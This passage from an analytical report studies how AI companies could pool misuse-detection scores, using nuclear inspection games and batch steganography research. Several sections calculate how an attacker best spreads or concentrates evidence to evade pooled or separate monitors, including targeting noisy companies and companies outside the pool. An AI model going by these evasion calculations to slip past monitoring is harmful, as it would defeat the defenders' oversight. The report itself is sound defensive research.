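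Companies are rarely equally noisy, and an attacker will concentrate on a noisy one. Suppose one of the hundred has a score with a standard deviation of 20 instead of 1. The sum's variance rises from 100 to 499, and the attacker does best by leaving 24 of the 30 units of trace at the noisy company and 0.06 at each of the others. The chance of detection falls to 38%. If the other companies left the noisy one out of the pool, the attacker could do everything there. Reducing the noise at that company would help the whole group more than an equal reduction anywhere else.

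The pooled sum is also poor at finding a small attack at a single company. If an attacker leaves a trace of 5 at one company and nothing elsewhere, that company's separate test catches it 96% of the time, compared with 13% for the pooled test. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an attacker with a total trace of 5 would do better to spread it. But not every attacker is so careful, and some want something only one company has.

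The companies can guard against both evenly spread and concentrated attacks by dividing their allowance for false alarms between the pooled test and the separate tests. If the pooled test gets 4% and the separate tests share 1%, the pooled test still catches the evenly spread attack 89% of the time, and the separate tests catch the concentrated one 90% of the time. Pooling therefore works best when each company also keeps its own monitor.

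### What the 91% depends on

The 91% figure depends on normal errors, known variances, a common total, and a willingness to wait for the alarm.

Burr and colleagues treat nuclear balances as normally distributed because each balance combines many measurements, whose errors tend to add up to a bell curve. A company's suspicion score may be far from normal if most days bring no alerts and a few bring many. This probably harms the separate tests more than the pooled one, because their thresholds are more than three standard deviations out, where a small departure from the bell curve can multiply the number of false alarms. The pooled threshold is only 1.645 standard deviations out, and a sum of a hundred scores is usually closer to normal than any one of them. A few companies with very erratic scores could still dominate the sum.

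Known variances are a stronger assumption, because inspectors have to estimate the covariance matrix. Burr and Hamada, in *Bayesian Updating of Material Balances Covariance Matrices Using Training Data*, call this matrix the key quantity that determines the chance of detecting a loss. Error estimates can differ depending on how they are made. For one method of measuring uranium enrichment, Burr and colleagues report a random error of up to about 1% when calculated from known sources of error, but 2% to 4% when estimated from measurement data on drums of uranium oxide.

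If the companies' scores were twice as noisy as they believed, the pooled test would raise a false alarm 21% of the time instead of 5%. Correcting the threshold would bring false alarms back to 5% but reduce detection to 44%. Companies also have to estimate normal noise from past traffic, so they may count a long-running attack as normal.

Shared errors do even more damage. Burr and colleagues distinguish random errors, which differ from one measurement to the next, from systematic errors, such as a calibration fault that affects every measurement in an inspection period. Companies that buy the same monitoring product may share errors in the same way. Even a slight correlation matters when a hundred scores are added, because there are 4,950 pairs of companies:

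| Correlation between any two companies' scores | Detection by the pooled sum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 34% |

Shared errors also make it more important for the attacker to reach every company. Suppose the correlation is 0.05 and the attack again reaches only 50 companies, and the group knows which ones. The other 50 then serve as controls, because a shared error moves their scores but the attack does not. The best weighted test detects the attack 95% of the time, compared with 34% if the attack reaches all 100.

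The assumption that measurements can be added into a common total fits AI companies least well. Kilograms missing in March can be added to kilograms missing in April, but one company's suspicion score may measure something different from another's. The scores must also be about the same possible attacker, or at least the same kind of activity in the same period. If companies cannot link accounts, each has to score its traffic as a whole. An attack then has to stand out against fluctuations in the activity of all honest users, and a pooled alarm doesn't identify which accounts to block.

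Harmless changes can add up just as an attack does. Suppose a harmless new use of AI agents raises every company's score by 0.1. The pooled test's false-alarm probability rises from 5% to 26%, while the separate tests' rises only to 7%. A pooled alarm should therefore start an investigation rather than trigger automatic blocks at a hundred companies. Avenhaus likewise treats an alarm in nuclear accounting as a first step, with further checks before anyone concludes that material was stolen.

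The total trace must also stay the same however the attacker divides the attempts, which is not true if every company checks new accounts at sign-up.

### When a late alarm is costly

The inspector runs the pooled test only after all the evidence is in. In the basic game this delay does no harm, because an alarm at the end is as good as an earlier one. Avenhaus and Zamir also study a two-period game in which the inspector may raise an alarm after the first period. If time has no value and the operator cannot change plans, the inspector never raises that early alarm. The test at the end still uses the plain sum, except in extra equilibria that arise when one period's errors are much larger than the other's and strongly correlated with them.

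Avenhaus found that if an inspector checks the running total after each of two periods, the operator's best response is to take nothing in the first. In every case Avenhaus calculated, the inspector did best by saving the entire false-alarm allowance for the final check.

Avenhaus and Zamir then add a penalty for late detection. If no alarm comes until the second period, the inspector loses an extra d times the amount of material taken in the first. Both sides see the first difference, and the operator can then finish the theft or retreat. They prove that both sides use thresholds in any equilibrium. The inspector raises an alarm if the first difference is too high. Otherwise, the higher the first difference was, the stricter the inspector is in the second period. The operator retreats if the first difference is too high for the amount already taken.

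The resulting equations are too complex to solve exactly, so Avenhaus and Zamir calculated equilibria in which the operator either behaves honestly or follows a single plan for the theft. The table shows three of their cases, which differ only in how much delay matters. The last column was calculated for this report from Theorem 2.6. It uses a variance of 0.8 for the sum, which reproduces their figures when delay hardly matters.

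| Cost of delay, d | Share taken in period one | Threshold for an early alarm | False-alarm probability | Detection probability | Detection by the final sum alone, same false-alarm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 3.28 | 8% | 39% | 39% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 2.27 | 9% | 39% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 32% | 1.72 | 11% | 40% | 45% |

As the penalty for delay grows, the inspector raises early alarms more readily and the operator postpones more of the theft. The second test gives less weight to the first period's difference, so it is no longer a plain sum of the differences. In the last row, checking early lowers the chance of detection by about five percentage points compared with a single test at the end.

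The operator never retreats in these equilibria, because any first difference high enough to make retreat worthwhile has already set off the inspector's alarm. Avenhaus and Zamir believe that the equilibrium generally has this form and that thresholds also work for more than two periods, but they prove neither. An attacker of AI services would know less than the plant operator in their model, who sees the same measurements as the inspector. The attacker can usually see a block but not a rising suspicion score, and so has less warning of when to stop.

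Nuclear inspectors want detection to be early as well as reliable, so the IAEA, the international agency that inspects civilian nuclear plants, provides for interim checks within an accounting period. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency's advisers proposed numerical goals in 1977 for detection time, detection probability and false-alarm probability, though only as provisional guidelines. A 1981 statement quoted by Avenhaus gave timeliness less weight than sensitivity.

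More frequent checks do not always detect theft sooner. Avenhaus and Frick calculated the average time to detection for a realistic plant and found that it first fell and then rose as the number of checks increased, because each check covered a shorter period and was less likely to reveal the theft. They suggest setting a minimum detection probability first and then checking as often as that minimum allows.

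The same procedure would suit a group of companies, but the right minimum chance of detection depends on what the attacker wants. If the attacker needs a complete set of pieces, an alarm is early enough as long as it comes before the last piece. Fraud costs money each day it continues, so the companies may reasonably accept a lower chance of detecting it in return for an earlier alarm.

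## How much can go undetected as the number of defenders grows

With a hundred companies, the pooled test caught an evenly spread attack 91% of the time and separate tests caught it 13% of the time. Both rates depend on the number of companies, because an attacker with more companies to choose from can leave less evidence at each one. No published work seems to have calculated this effect for AI companies. The closest problem that has been worked out is in research on hidden messages, where a sender divides a message among many images and someone else combines evidence from all of them.

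### Hiding a message in many images

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent, such as a digital photograph. The original photograph is called the cover, and the person looking for hidden messages is called the warden. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006), Ker imagines a criminal who wants to hide data among the pictures on his computer. He can fill a few pictures or put a little in each of many. Police who seize the computer have an imperfect detector. If they test every picture separately, some will look suspicious even if he has hidden nothing, so they need a way to combine the results.

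Ker's model has N pictures, called covers, of equal capacity. The sender picks a fraction r of them at random and fills each to a proportion p of its capacity. The message takes up a fixed share B of the collection's capacity, so rp = B. The warden's detector estimates how full each picture is, with some random error. Hiding data shifts the estimate by p and leaves the spread of the errors unchanged. Each picture corresponds to a company, and the hidden data to the trace.

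Ker analysed three ways of combining the estimates. At a constant risk of detection, the amount the sender could hide generally grew only with the square root of the number of pictures, so with four times as many pictures, the sender could hide twice as much.

Ker's experiments used 14,000 greyscale photographs from a stock-photo CD, in batches of 10 to 4,000, and ran tens of millions of rounds of hiding and detection. Pooled detection was unreliable when the message filled 1% of the capacity of 10 pictures, 0.3% of 100 or 0.1% of 1,000, which is enough to fill 0.1, 0.3 and 1 whole picture respectively. A hundred times as many pictures could hide about ten times as much data at a similar risk of detection, as the square-root law predicts. When Ker kept the percentage constant and added more pictures, detection quickly became reliable.

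### Why the square root appears

Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, dates the square-root conjecture to 2005 and the first proof to 2006, and gives a short proof for a simplified case. Suppose the covers contain n independent random bits, each equal to 1 with probability u. The sender uses about m of them at random, and a bit that carries part of the message equals 1 with a different probability, v. The proof has two halves:

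- If m grows faster than √n, the warden can simply count the 1s. The message shifts the expected count by m(v − u), while chance moves it by only about √n, so the shift eventually stands out as clearly as the warden could wish.
- If m grows more slowly than √n, no test works. The warden sees bits that equal 1 with probability u + (m/n)(v − u), which is very close to u. The statistical evidence in each bit is roughly proportional to the square of that small difference, or (m/n)². Over n bits it adds up to about m²/n, which shrinks towards zero, and every possible detector ends up little better than guessing.

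Spreading helps the sender, but only to a limited degree, because the evidence in each place grows with the square of the trace left there. Spreading the same message over twice as many places halves the trace in each and quarters the evidence there, so the total evidence falls by half. The sender can then hide about 1.4 times (√2) as much before the total returns to its earlier level. Ker and others later extended the proof to bits that each depend on the one before, and found the same pattern in the performance of real detectors.

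Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) describe a parallel law for radio in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. A transmitter wants to reach a receiver without a warden noticing the transmission. If the transmitter and receiver share a secret in advance, they can exchange a number of bits proportional to √n over n uses of a noisy channel, and the warden's false-alarm and miss probabilities will still add up to nearly 1, about the same as for guessing. If the transmitter sends more than that, either the warden eventually detects it or the receiver cannot read the message reliably. Bali, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Validation of Provably Covert Communication Using Software-Defined Radio*, ran the first radio-frequency test of the law, with 1,000 trials at each of eight durations from half a second to almost six seconds. The warden's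 error rate stayed constant as transmissions got longer when the transmitter kept to the square-root limit, but the best detector's error rate fell quickly with time when the transmitter sent at a fixed rate.

### From a hundred companies to ten thousand

For companies, the formulas from the previous section give the total trace M at which the chance of detection reaches 50%. The assumptions are the same, including independent scores, a 5% chance of any false alarm and an evenly spread trace.

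The pooled test's detection probability is Φ(M/√n − 1.645), which equals 50% when M = 1.645√n. At that point, M is about 16 for 100 companies and 165 for 10,000.

For separate tests at 10,000 companies, the calculation takes three steps:

1. The companies share the 5% allowance, so each may raise a false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95^(1/10,000), or about 5 in a million. This puts each company's threshold at 4.412 standard deviations.
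2. For a 50% chance that at least one company raises an alarm during the attack, each must do so with probability 1 − 0.5^(1/10,000), or about 69 in a million. The attack must therefore bring the average score to 3.811 standard deviations below the threshold.
3. The trace at each company is 4.412 − 3.811 = 0.601, and the total is about 6,000.

| Companies | Trace per company, separate tests | Total, separate tests | Total, pooled test | Ratio of totals |
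|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82 | 82 | 16 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 6,010 | 165 | 37 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 495,000 | 1,645 | 301 |

When companies test separately, the total trace that goes undetected grows almost in proportion to the number of companies, because the trace each one overlooks hardly falls. Adding companies makes each one's threshold stricter but also gives more chances for one of them to detect the attacker by luck, and the two effects nearly cancel. For large n, the trace per company is approximately 2.6/√(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm and 2.6 comes from the chosen 5% and 50%. Going from a hundred companies to a million therefore lowers the trace per company by only about 40%, whereas under the pooled test it falls a hundredfold, from 0.16 to 0.0016.

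Suppose each attempt leaves a trace of 0.3 and succeeds 1% of the time. With 10,000 companies that judge attempts separately, an attacker who accepts a 50% chance of detection can make about 20,000 attempts and expect 200 successes. Against the pooled test, the same attacker can make about 550 attempts and expect five or six successes.

Pooling everyone's evidence works well against attacks that grow with the number of companies, but poorly against a small attack spread across a very large number of them. A fraudster who wants to hit every company leaves a total trace proportional to n. With a trace of 0.3 at each of 10,000 companies, the pooled test is practically certain to detect the fraud, while separate tests detect it 18% of the time. But an attacker who needs only a fixed total is harder to detect when there are more companies to spread it across. With a total trace of 30, the pooled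 test detects the attack 91% of the time among 100 companies but only 9% of the time among 10,000.

### When the attacker should concentrate

So far the attacker has spread the trace evenly. Ker found, to his own surprise, that the sender should often do the opposite and fill a few pictures completely. The best plan depends on how the warden combines the evidence:

| How the warden combines the estimates | Sender's best plan |
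|---|---|
| Counts how many are above zero | Fill a few pictures |
| Averages them | Any division is equally safe |
| Uses a likelihood-ratio test | Spread a small message, but put a large one in a few pictures |
| Counts how many are above a very high threshold | Avoid full pictures |

A warden who only counts estimates above zero gives an image full of hidden data no more weight than one that is nearly empty. The same weakness affects the scheme in which companies report only whether their scores are above or below normal. If the attacker leaves a trace of 3 at each of ten companies instead of spreading the same total evenly, that scheme's chance of detection falls from 75% to about 23%. Separate tests that share a 1% false-alarm allowance would catch this concentrated attack 93% of the time.

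The likelihood-ratio test is harder to evade. It estimates r and p from the data, then compares how probable all the readings are with and without a hidden message. Concentrating the data in a few pictures can still work against it because the detector's errors have long tails, so ordinary pictures sometimes produce extreme readings. With the error distribution Ker used in his calculations, a full picture typically gives the warden only about 2.2 times as much evidence as a picture filled to a tenth, so one full picture is much safer than ten pictures each filled to a tenth. With normally distributed errors, a full picture would give a hundred times as much evidence as one filled to a tenth.

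For very small amounts, evidence still grows with the square of the amount, even when the tails are long, so a small enough message is safest spread thinly over every picture. Ker's calculations show the best plan switching abruptly from spreading to concentrating at roughly 0.1% to 0.5% of total capacity. In the experiments, concentrating was the best plan against the likelihood-ratio test at every size tested, though its advantage had begun to shrink at 0.1%.

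If companies' suspicion scores followed Ker's long-tailed distribution, a hundred separate tests would need a threshold of about 31 times the distribution's scale, compared with 3.3 standard deviations under normal errors. The companies' own monitors would then be much worse at catching a concentrated attack.

Averaging also works less well when the errors have long tails. If the tails are so long that the variance is infinite, as in the distribution that best fitted Ker's photographs, the amount that can escape an averaging warden grows faster than the square root of the number of pictures. For those photographs, the formula implies that a hundred times as many pictures would hide about 17 times as much, rather than 10 times. With the likelihood-ratio test, the amount still grows as the square root, but the test requires a good model of the errors.

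The sender should concentrate if the warden counts positive readings but spread if the warden looks only for extreme ones, so neither side can safely settle on one plan. Ker describes this as a game with no "pure" solution, solved only in a few special cases. It has the same circular structure as the inspection game. Researchers are still looking for good ways to combine the evidence, and *Transformers for Pooled Steganalysis* (2025) is a recent attempt.

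### Some places are harder to check

Ker assumed that all pictures are equally easy to check, but later researchers dropped that assumption. In *Practical Strategies for Content-Adaptive Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (Cogranne, Sedighi and Fridrich, 2017), the sender divides the message in the way that works best against a warden who knows everything, including how the message is divided.

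Dworetzky and Fridrich, in *Explaining the Bag Gain in Batch Steganography* (2023), work out how such a sender should divide the message when the detector's response rises linearly with the amount hidden. If the detector responds equally strongly to all pictures, the sender should spread the message evenly. Otherwise, the amount hidden in each picture should be inversely proportional to the square of the detector's response strength for that picture, up to the picture's capacity. A picture for which the detector responds half as strongly gets four times as much, just as the nuclear plant operator takes four times as much in a period with twice the measurement error.

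Differences in how hard pictures are to check also explain an odd experimental result. When a sender hides the same average amount per picture, the square-root law implies that larger batches should be easier to detect. In practice, detection first became harder as batches grew and only later became easier. A small batch may contain no hard-to-check pictures, whereas a larger one probably contains some that can hold most of the message. The effect disappears if the sender ignores these differences and spreads the message evenly.

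The amount that goes undetected can even grow faster than the square root of the number of pictures, because some pictures barely respond to hidden data. In *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025) tested batches of 16 to 4,096 pictures with four detectors. When sender and warden used the same detector, the amount that could be hidden at constant risk grew roughly as n^0.77 to n^0.85, depending on the detector. At an exponent of 0.8, a hundred times as many pictures hide about 40 times as much. The square root still describes how much evidence a group can overlook, but the sender can put large messages in pictures where they leave little evidence.

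The number of attempts can therefore grow faster than the trace they leave. If some companies' monitors hardly respond to a certain kind of attack, the attacker can make most attempts at those companies, and pooling those monitors' scores with everyone else's adds little.

But the attacker has to know which companies those are. When Dworetzky and Fridrich gave the sender a different detector from the warden's, the exponent usually fell, even when the sender's detector was the better one. The exponent was lowest when the sender completely filled the pictures that an older, weaker detector rated safest. Against wardens with neural-network detectors, it was only 0.13 to 0.40, so the sender would have done better to spread the message evenly. Companies can therefore gain from monitors that an attacker cannot copy or test against, even if they are no more accurate than the ones on the market.

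### When nobody knows what normal looks like

The square-root law assumes that the attack leaves some trace and that the warden knows what the evidence looks like when there is no attack. If either assumption fails, the undetected total can grow in proportion to n.

A sender who exactly matches the statistics of ordinary covers leaves nothing to detect, and Ker notes that capacity then grows linearly. He also asks how anyone could know that a real system had achieved this. Similarly, an attempt against the companies that looks exactly like ordinary use has a trace of zero, so pooling the traces of ten thousand such attempts does not help detect them.

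The warden's ignorance is probably the more common problem. Ker's detector was almost unbiased on the 14,000 photographs, with an average error of 0.00018. On some other kinds of picture, such as colour images that had never been compressed, its estimates were often too high by 0.005 or more. An error of that size hardly matters for one picture, but if it is constant, it looks exactly like a message that fills 0.5% of every picture, so in a large batch it causes a great many false alarms in the pooled tests.

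The harmless new use of AI agents from the previous section would cause companies the same trouble. It raises every company's score by 0.1, so with 10,000 companies the sum of the scores rises by ten standard deviations and a false alarm is practically certain.

The group could raise its threshold to allow for harmless rises of up to 0.1 per company. The attacker can then use the whole allowance in a period with no harmless rise. The table shows the earlier calculation with this allowance added to both kinds of test.

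| Companies | Total, separate tests | Total, pooled test | Ratio of totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 | 26 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 7,010 | 1,160 | 6.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 595,000 | 102,000 | 5.9 |

Pooling still helps, but its advantage stops growing at about six times, and the undetected total becomes nearly proportional to the number of companies.

As another remedy, Ker suggests treating the common shift as unknown and looking for pictures that differ from the rest. This detects a sender who uses only some of the pictures but misses one who uses all of them equally. If companies compared themselves with one another in this way, a careful attacker would have a reason to spread attempts evenly across all of them.

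Independent errors in the companies' baselines do less damage than a shared error. Suppose each company estimates its own normal average from an earlier period of the same length with no attack. The errors in these estimates are independent, so they mostly cancel in the sum. The pooled test's total rises from 16 to 23 for 100 companies and from 165 to 233 for 10,000, so it still grows with the square root of the number of companies. *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (Ker, 2010) proves a parallel to this law for detectors with imperfect knowledge of the covers. The law breaks down when the companies share the same error, because adding more companies does not average it out.

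Uncertainty about noise can have a similar effect in radio. Bali and colleagues note that if the warden does not know how strong the background noise is, the transmitter can in theory send an amount proportional to n. They advise caution about such results because a warden who observes the signal continuously may still detect transmissions that exceed the square root of n.

Ker had considered small biases unimportant when detectors judged one picture at a time, but removing them became the best way to improve pooled detection. Similarly, a large group of companies would gain more from agreeing on what normal traffic looks like this week than from recruiting another thousand members.

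## When pooled monitoring changes the decision to attack

So far, this report has assumed that an attack occurs and considered how often defenders detect it. Pooled monitoring can also prevent the attack, but only if it raises the chance of detection past the point where the attacker no longer expects to gain from attacking. A smaller increase leaves the attacker willing to accept the risk, and a further increase makes no difference to an attacker who has already given up.

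Where that point lies depends on what each side stands to gain and lose, which did not matter for choosing the best test.

### The deterrence condition

Avenhaus and Zamir give payoffs for the nuclear version of the game. An undetected attack is worth 1 to the attacker and costs the defender 1, and every other payoff is measured on that scale. The defender's payoff comes first:

| | Attacker refrains | Attacker attacks |
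|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Alarm | −e, −h | −a, −b |

Here *b* is the attacker's loss from being caught, and *h* is the smaller loss that a false alarm causes someone who has done nothing. The defender loses *e* from a false alarm and *a* from a detected attack, both less than 1.

If the miss probability is β, an attack earns the attacker an average of β − b(1 − β). Refraining earns −hα, because a false alarm may still come. The attacker therefore refrains when

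β < (b − hα)/(1 + b).

Suppose b = 4, the same ratio of loss to gain as in the first two-by-two game, and h is close to zero because an attacker who refrains has no account to lose. The attacker then refrains when β is below 0.8, so a detection probability just above 20% is enough to deter the attack.

With separate tests, the hundred companies detect the attack 13% of the time, so the attacker gains 0.87 − 4 × 0.13 = 0.35 on average. Pooling the tests raises detection to 91%, which turns that gain into an average loss of about 3.55.

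Pooling changes the decision to attack only if b, the attacker's loss if caught as a multiple of the prize, is between about 0.1 and 6.5. The separate tests already deter the attack when b is higher, and even the pooled test fails to deter it when b is lower. The range is wide, but it excludes attackers who risk only a disposable account.

These comparisons hold the group's false-alarm probability at 5%. If the companies accepted 8%, separate tests would also reach 20% detection. The pooled test can reach 20% with a false-alarm probability of 0.006%. If the companies ran the test once a day, separate tests would produce a false alarm about every 12 days, and the pooled test about every 45 years. The 45-year figure assumes that the data follow a bell curve almost four standard deviations from the mean, which real data rarely do, so the true interval would probably be much shorter. Even so,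 for a group that cares only about deterrence, the main benefit of pooling is fewer false alarms against honest users.

### Keeping the promise to monitor

All this assumes that the companies commit to a test. Commitment can deter every attack, as in the two-by-two game. Avenhaus and Zamir proved this for their game in earlier work with Akira Okada.

Behaviour can change abruptly at the deterrence threshold. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study an authority that pays benefits and commits to auditing some claims. In their example, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2, and anyone caught falsely claiming 2 pays a penalty of 4. Everyone who qualifies for 1 lies if the authority audits fewer than a quarter of the larger claims, and nobody lies if it audits more. The authority's average payoff jumps from 0.25 to almost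 1.9 as auditing rises past a quarter. At exactly a quarter, applicants are indifferent, and Das and colleagues assume they do whatever is worst for the authority, so it should audit slightly more than that.

Without commitment, some attacks always remain. The game has a unique equilibrium, in which the attacker attacks with a probability q strictly between 0 and 1 (Avenhaus and Zamir, Theorem 2.8). The incentives are circular, as in the two-by-two game.

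The attacker's payoffs determine the false-alarm probability. In equilibrium the attacker must be indifferent, so the defender uses the α at which β equals (b − hα)/(1 + b). The defender's payoffs determine the attack rate. Let s be the extra detection probability that the defender gains per unit of extra false-alarm probability. Raising α slightly then costs the defender e when there is no attack and saves (1 − a)s when there is one. These balance when (1 − q)e = q(1 − a)s, which gives

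q = e/(e + (1 − a)s).

The table applies these formulas to the hundred companies, with b = 4, h = 0, e = 0.1 and a = 0.2. Avenhaus and Zamir do not consider groups of companies, so the figures extend their result.

| | Separate tests | Pooled test |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm probability | 8% | 0.006% |
| Detection probability | 20% | 20% |
| Attack rate without commitment | 1 in 18 | 1 in 9,000 |
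| Defenders' average loss without commitment | 0.054 | 0.0001 |
| Defenders' average loss with commitment | 0.008 | 0.000006 |

The detection probability is the same in both columns. Once both sides have adjusted, a group that pools its evidence catches the same share of attacks as one that doesn't, but it faces far fewer attacks and raises far fewer false alarms. The share of attacks caught therefore doesn't measure the benefit of pooling.

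Avenhaus and Zamir also find a second equilibrium in a version of the game where an alarm harms the operator equally whether or not the operator has cheated. In this equilibrium, which they call "open conflict", the operator always cheats and the inspector always raises an alarm. Further checks after an alarm help avoid this outcome because they let the companies treat a wrongly suspected user better than an attacker.

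A group of companies would probably hire someone to run the pool, which would make it harder to commit to a level of monitoring. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) models an authority that delegates monitoring and sees only how many offenders the monitor catches, not how hard the monitor looked or how much misbehaviour there was. A low count may mean that monitoring is strict and few people offend, or that monitoring is lax and most offenders escape. When several levels of monitoring would produce the same count, the authority can induce only the lowest of them. Companies could reduce this problem by planting test attacks of known size and checking whether the pool finds them.

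### Heavier penalties

Buechel and Muehlheusser also find that a heavier punishment can weaken deterrence, because it lowers the highest level of monitoring the authority can induce. This resembles the paradox of the two-by-two game, where a heavier penalty reduced inspections but not attacks.

In Avenhaus and Zamir's game, the paradox holds exactly only if the alarm carries no information, as when the inspector decides by tossing a coin. Then s is always 1, and the attack rate, e/(1 + e − a), does not depend on b. When the alarm is informative, a heavier penalty lets the defender raise fewer alarms, keeping only those with the strongest evidence. This increases detection per false alarm, so s rises and the attack rate falls.

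The detection probability also falls, which can cancel the benefit. Avenhaus and Zamir calculated the effect of raising b from 0.4 to 6 for a two-period theft in which delay hardly matters. The probability of a theft fell from 87% to 41%, but the probability of missing a theft that occurred rose from 14% to 84%. As a result, the overall probability of an undetected theft rose from 12% to a peak of 38%, then eased to 35%. Similarly, for the hundred companies with separate tests, raising b from 4 to 9 lowers the attack rate from 5.5% to 4.8% and detection from 20% to 10%, so undetected attacks stay at 4.4%.

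Commitment removes this problem too. Das and colleagues prove that in their model, where the authority commits to its audits, a heavier penalty or a cheaper audit never makes the authority worse off.

Laboratory experiments support the paradox only in part. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play an inspection game for money at the University of Leipzig. Half could steal from one another, gaining 5 points per theft, and the other half could pay 5 points to inspect someone and earn 10 for catching a thief. The penalty was 6 points for 15 rounds and 25 points for another 15, with the order reversed in a second experiment. The table compares the equilibrium with the range covering the middle half of the rounds in each experiment.

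| | Light penalty | Heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts, predicted | 50% | 50% |
| Thefts, observed | 54–66% and 64–72% | 33–46% and 44–52% |
| Inspections, predicted | 83% | 20% |
| Inspections, observed | 48–56% and 54–64% | 31–40% and 42–56% |

Heavier penalties reduced inspections, but by much less than predicted, and they also reduced theft. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, reports the same pattern, apparently from the same experiment, and finds that people learn slowly in this game.

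Rauhut and Junker then simulated players who decided partly from experience and partly at random. Players whose decisions were about half random matched the human results well. With no randomness, the players' behaviour matched the equilibrium on average but swung widely around it. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because people are imperfect strategists. If so, penalties may work less well against automated attackers that learn quickly, though nobody in these experiments played against software.

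The theory also implies that rewarding inspectors should reduce crime without increasing inspections. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested this with 200 people. Crime fell, as predicted, but inspections rose too. In another experiment, *Encouraging compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) found that fines reduced rule-breaking, while bonuses had weaker effects than the theory predicted. The evidence therefore fits the theory better on inspectors' incentives than on penalties. Pooling changes the inspectors' incentives because it increases detection per false alarm.

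A larger recent experiment found that enforcers sometimes do the opposite of what the paradox predicts. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) put 675 people into groups of three. One member could take money meant for the German Red Cross, and the enforcement side set a penalty and a detection probability, both at a cost. Higher penalties came with more monitoring when a player chose the penalty, but not when a computer drew it at random. This is a weak test of the equilibrium because enforcers earned nothing for a catch, so any monitoring above the minimum reflected motives other than money.

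The potential thieves in that experiment saw the penalty but not the probability of detection, and their average guess of that probability hardly changed with the penalty. About a third expected more monitoring at higher penalties, and about a third expected less. Companies that rely on deterrence therefore have to make their monitoring known, because they cannot expect attackers to infer strong monitoring from harsh terms of service.

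*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) offers a different reason why penalties might work. In its simulations, members of a finite population copy others who do better, until chance eliminates one of the strategies. Crime is likely to die out when penalties are either heavy or only slightly larger than the gain from crime, and intermediate penalties work least well. If inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens, the penalty stops mattering, and crime that starts out rare takes over. The result depends on extinct strategies never returning, so it probably applies only loosely to AI services, which constantly meet new attackers.

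### When pooling changes nothing

The deterrence condition also shows when pooling does not change the attacker's decision. In one such case, the attacker has so much to lose that separate tests are already enough to deter an attack. Pooling then prevents no attacks, but it still spares honest users some false alarms.

At the other extreme, pooled detection may still be too weak to deter an attack. A total trace of 30 spread over 10,000 companies instead of 100 has only a 9% chance of setting off the pooled test, so an attacker with b = 4 still attacks. Pooled detection would deter this attack only if b were above about 10.

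Pooling also fails against an attacker who needs only one attempt. If that attempt leaves a trace of 0.3 at one company, the chance of a pooled alarm is 5.3%, compared with 5% when nobody attacks. The companies have almost nothing to combine, so whether the attempt succeeds depends on the defences of the company that receives it.

Finally, if the companies cannot link the attempts, they may not know which accounts to block after a pooled alarm. Suppose an alarm hurts the attacker only when the companies identify the accounts involved, and the attacker otherwise keeps the gain. If they identify the accounts after one alarm in five, the effective detection probability drops from 91% to 18%, and the attack becomes worthwhile again. To deter it, they must identify the accounts after at least 22% of alarms.

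Some attackers respond to pooling by taking less, because fraud, unlike theft of bomb material, is profitable at any size. Suppose the gain is proportional to the total trace and the penalty for being caught is always four times the gain. The most profitable total is about 25 against separate tests and about 4.5 against the pooled test. Any total below 8 is still profitable against the pooled test, which detects it less than 20% of the time. Pooling cuts the attack by about four-fifths but does not prevent it. If the penalty is instead fixed at four times the gain from a trace of 30, no attack of any size is profitable against the pooled test. A penalty that does not shrink with the offence, such as a permanent ban from every company, deters small attacks much better than a proportional one.

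### Companies outside the pool

Few pools include every company, so suppose that 80 of the 100 companies pool their evidence and the other 20 keep testing separately. An attacker who knows which companies are in the pool can avoid them and spread the whole trace of 30 evenly across the other 20, leaving 1.5 at each. Each of those 20 then detects the attack with probability Φ(1.5 − 3.283), or about 3.7%, and the chance that at least one detects it is about 53%.

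Mixing is better for the attacker. The pool barely notices a small trace spread over 80 companies, and every unit left there relieves the outsiders, whose chance of detection climbs steeply as the trace grows. If the attacker leaves x in the pool, the chance of escaping every alarm is

Φ(1.75 − x/√80) × Φ(3.283 − (30 − x)/20)²⁰.

The first factor is the pooled test with a 4% false-alarm allowance, and the second is the 20 separate tests, which share the remaining 1%. The best choice is x ≈ 7.8, about 26% of the total, which lowers the chance of detection to 40%. The table repeats the calculation for pools of other sizes and counts an alarm from anyone, including a false alarm from the pool, so the 53% becomes 55%.

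| Companies in the pool | Detection if the attacker uses only outsiders | Detection with the best mix | Share of the trace left in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | – | 91% | 100% |
| 90 | 99% | 63% | 51% |
| 80 | 55% | 40% | 26% |
| 70 | 31% | 28% | 14% |
| 50 | 19% | 19% | 3% |
| 0 | 13% | 13% | – |

The first few companies to stay out reduce detection the most. Losing ten members lowers the pool's chance of detecting the attack by 28 percentage points, and losing the next ten lowers it by another 23. A 20% chance of detection is enough to deter an attacker with b = 4, so a pool of 80 or 70 deters the attack as well as a complete one does, and deterrence fails only when membership falls to a little over half. Deterring an attacker with b = 1 takes a 50% chance of detection, which a pool of 90 provides but a pool of 80 does not.

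If the attack goes ahead, it shifts towards companies outside the pool. With 80 companies in the pool and the best mix, each member receives a trace of about 0.1 and each outsider receives 1.1, compared with 0.3 for every company under an even split. Outsiders therefore receive almost four times their even share of the attack, which gives them a reason to join.

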